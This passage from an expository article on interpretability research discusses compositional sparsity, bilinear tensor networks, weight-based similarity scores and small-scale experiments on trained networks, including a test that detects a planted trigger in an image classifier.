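Refinement might also replace a few complicated boxes with a diagram too large to read. Gauderis and colleagues address this concern with a theorem about *compositional sparsity*. A function of *d* variables is compositionally sparse if it can be composed from functions that each depend on only a few variables, with the number of these functions growing at most polynomially in *d*. The position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves that every efficiently computable function has this property. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a small number of inputs.

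This helps explain why depth is useful. To approximate such a function with error $\varepsilon$, a deep network with the same structure as the function needs on the order of $d\varepsilon^{-2}$ parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need $\varepsilon^{-d}$. With 10 variables and an error of 0.1, that is 1,000 parameters compared with 10 billion, ignoring constants.

The theorem is much less informative about explanations. A network with random weights also computes an efficiently computable function, so it has a sparse diagram too, even though it has learned nothing. The boxes in that diagram may be individual logic gates with no meaning to a person. The theorem does rule out exponential growth in the diagram's size, but a number that grows polynomially can still be in the billions for a language model.

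Finding a good diagram is another problem. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function of this kind from examples of its inputs and outputs. Many narrower classes of functions are easy to learn, and training on the intermediate steps can make learning feasible. Interpretability researchers have the weights as well as examples, so the 1986 result doesn't directly apply to them. But the theorem doesn't provide a procedure for turning weights into a sparse diagram, and an algorithm might be hard to recover from weights, as it is from a scrambled program.

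### Tensor networks and tests on trained models

The paper reports no experiment on a trained transformer, and none of the related work described below calculates the compositional description length of one. One obstacle is measuring how complex each component is. The weights in a linear box are easy to count, but Bushnaq and colleagues found no principled way to measure the complexity of a network's nonlinear steps. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using *tensor networks*, which replace functions such as ReLU with multiplication.

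A *bilinear layer*, for example, multiplies its input by two weight matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. The output is a polynomial, and stacking such layers gives another polynomial, so researchers can compare the functions exactly. Suppose one layer multiplies $x_1 + x_2$ by $x_1 - x_2$, while another squares $x_1$ and $x_2$ and subtracts the second square from the first. Their weights differ, but expanding the product shows that both compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$.

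Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turn this idea into a similarity score that requires only the weights. The score is 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function for every input, up to a positive factor. It could therefore help to certify that a refinement is exact. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. They then measured how sharply each kind of similarity separated the networks from before and after this change:

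| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best, but it requires knowing about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity detects the change without that knowledge.

The score tests only whether the functions are the same, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as a test of "identical internal logic". The two layers that compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ would score 1 despite taking different steps. The researchers want the score to ignore how a network spreads a computation over neurons and layers. The score can confirm that a refinement preserves the function, but it can't show which decomposition describes the model's method.

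An earlier study came close to carrying out a compressive refinement on a trained network. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a network with three bilinear layers to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They rewrote the connections between layers without changing the network's function, then ranked the resulting dimensions by importance to the whole network. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions, starting with the least important, without losing accuracy. The network was about 85% accurate, compared with 87% for a similar network with ReLU.

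The simplified network was easier to inspect. Its input patterns included edge detectors and rough outlines of digits, and its first two layers were nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues report that analysing each layer separately misses this structure, which supports the criticism of piecewise methods. But they judged the patterns by eye, and the network was tiny by modern standards. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025), the other work that Gauderis and colleagues cite as promising early evidence, also relies on MNIST-scale experiments.

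Applying these methods to existing language models is harder. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that no equivalent exact representation exists for layers with ordinary nonlinear activation functions, so researchers have to train bilinear models from scratch. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did this with a two-layer attention-only transformer and used their score to follow its training. *TensorLens* (2026) does express a complete standard transformer as one tensor, but the tensor changes with the input, so no single tensor describes what the model does on all inputs.

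Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a small transformer to convert numerals into English number names. They assumed that the transformer learned reusable computations one at a time, and used snapshots from its training to identify these units. A model assembled from the units reproduced much of the transformer's behaviour. The study cites the work of Gauderis and colleagues as motivation but does not use their measure to choose the units.

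*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) also uses polynomials, here to describe the activations of an ordinary language model. Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Such features can capture curved shapes and clusters as well as single directions, and Dooms and colleagues argue that their description length is well defined. Between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, while the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable. Compositional description length is meant to guide that choice, but they did not calculate it for the competing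 decompositions.
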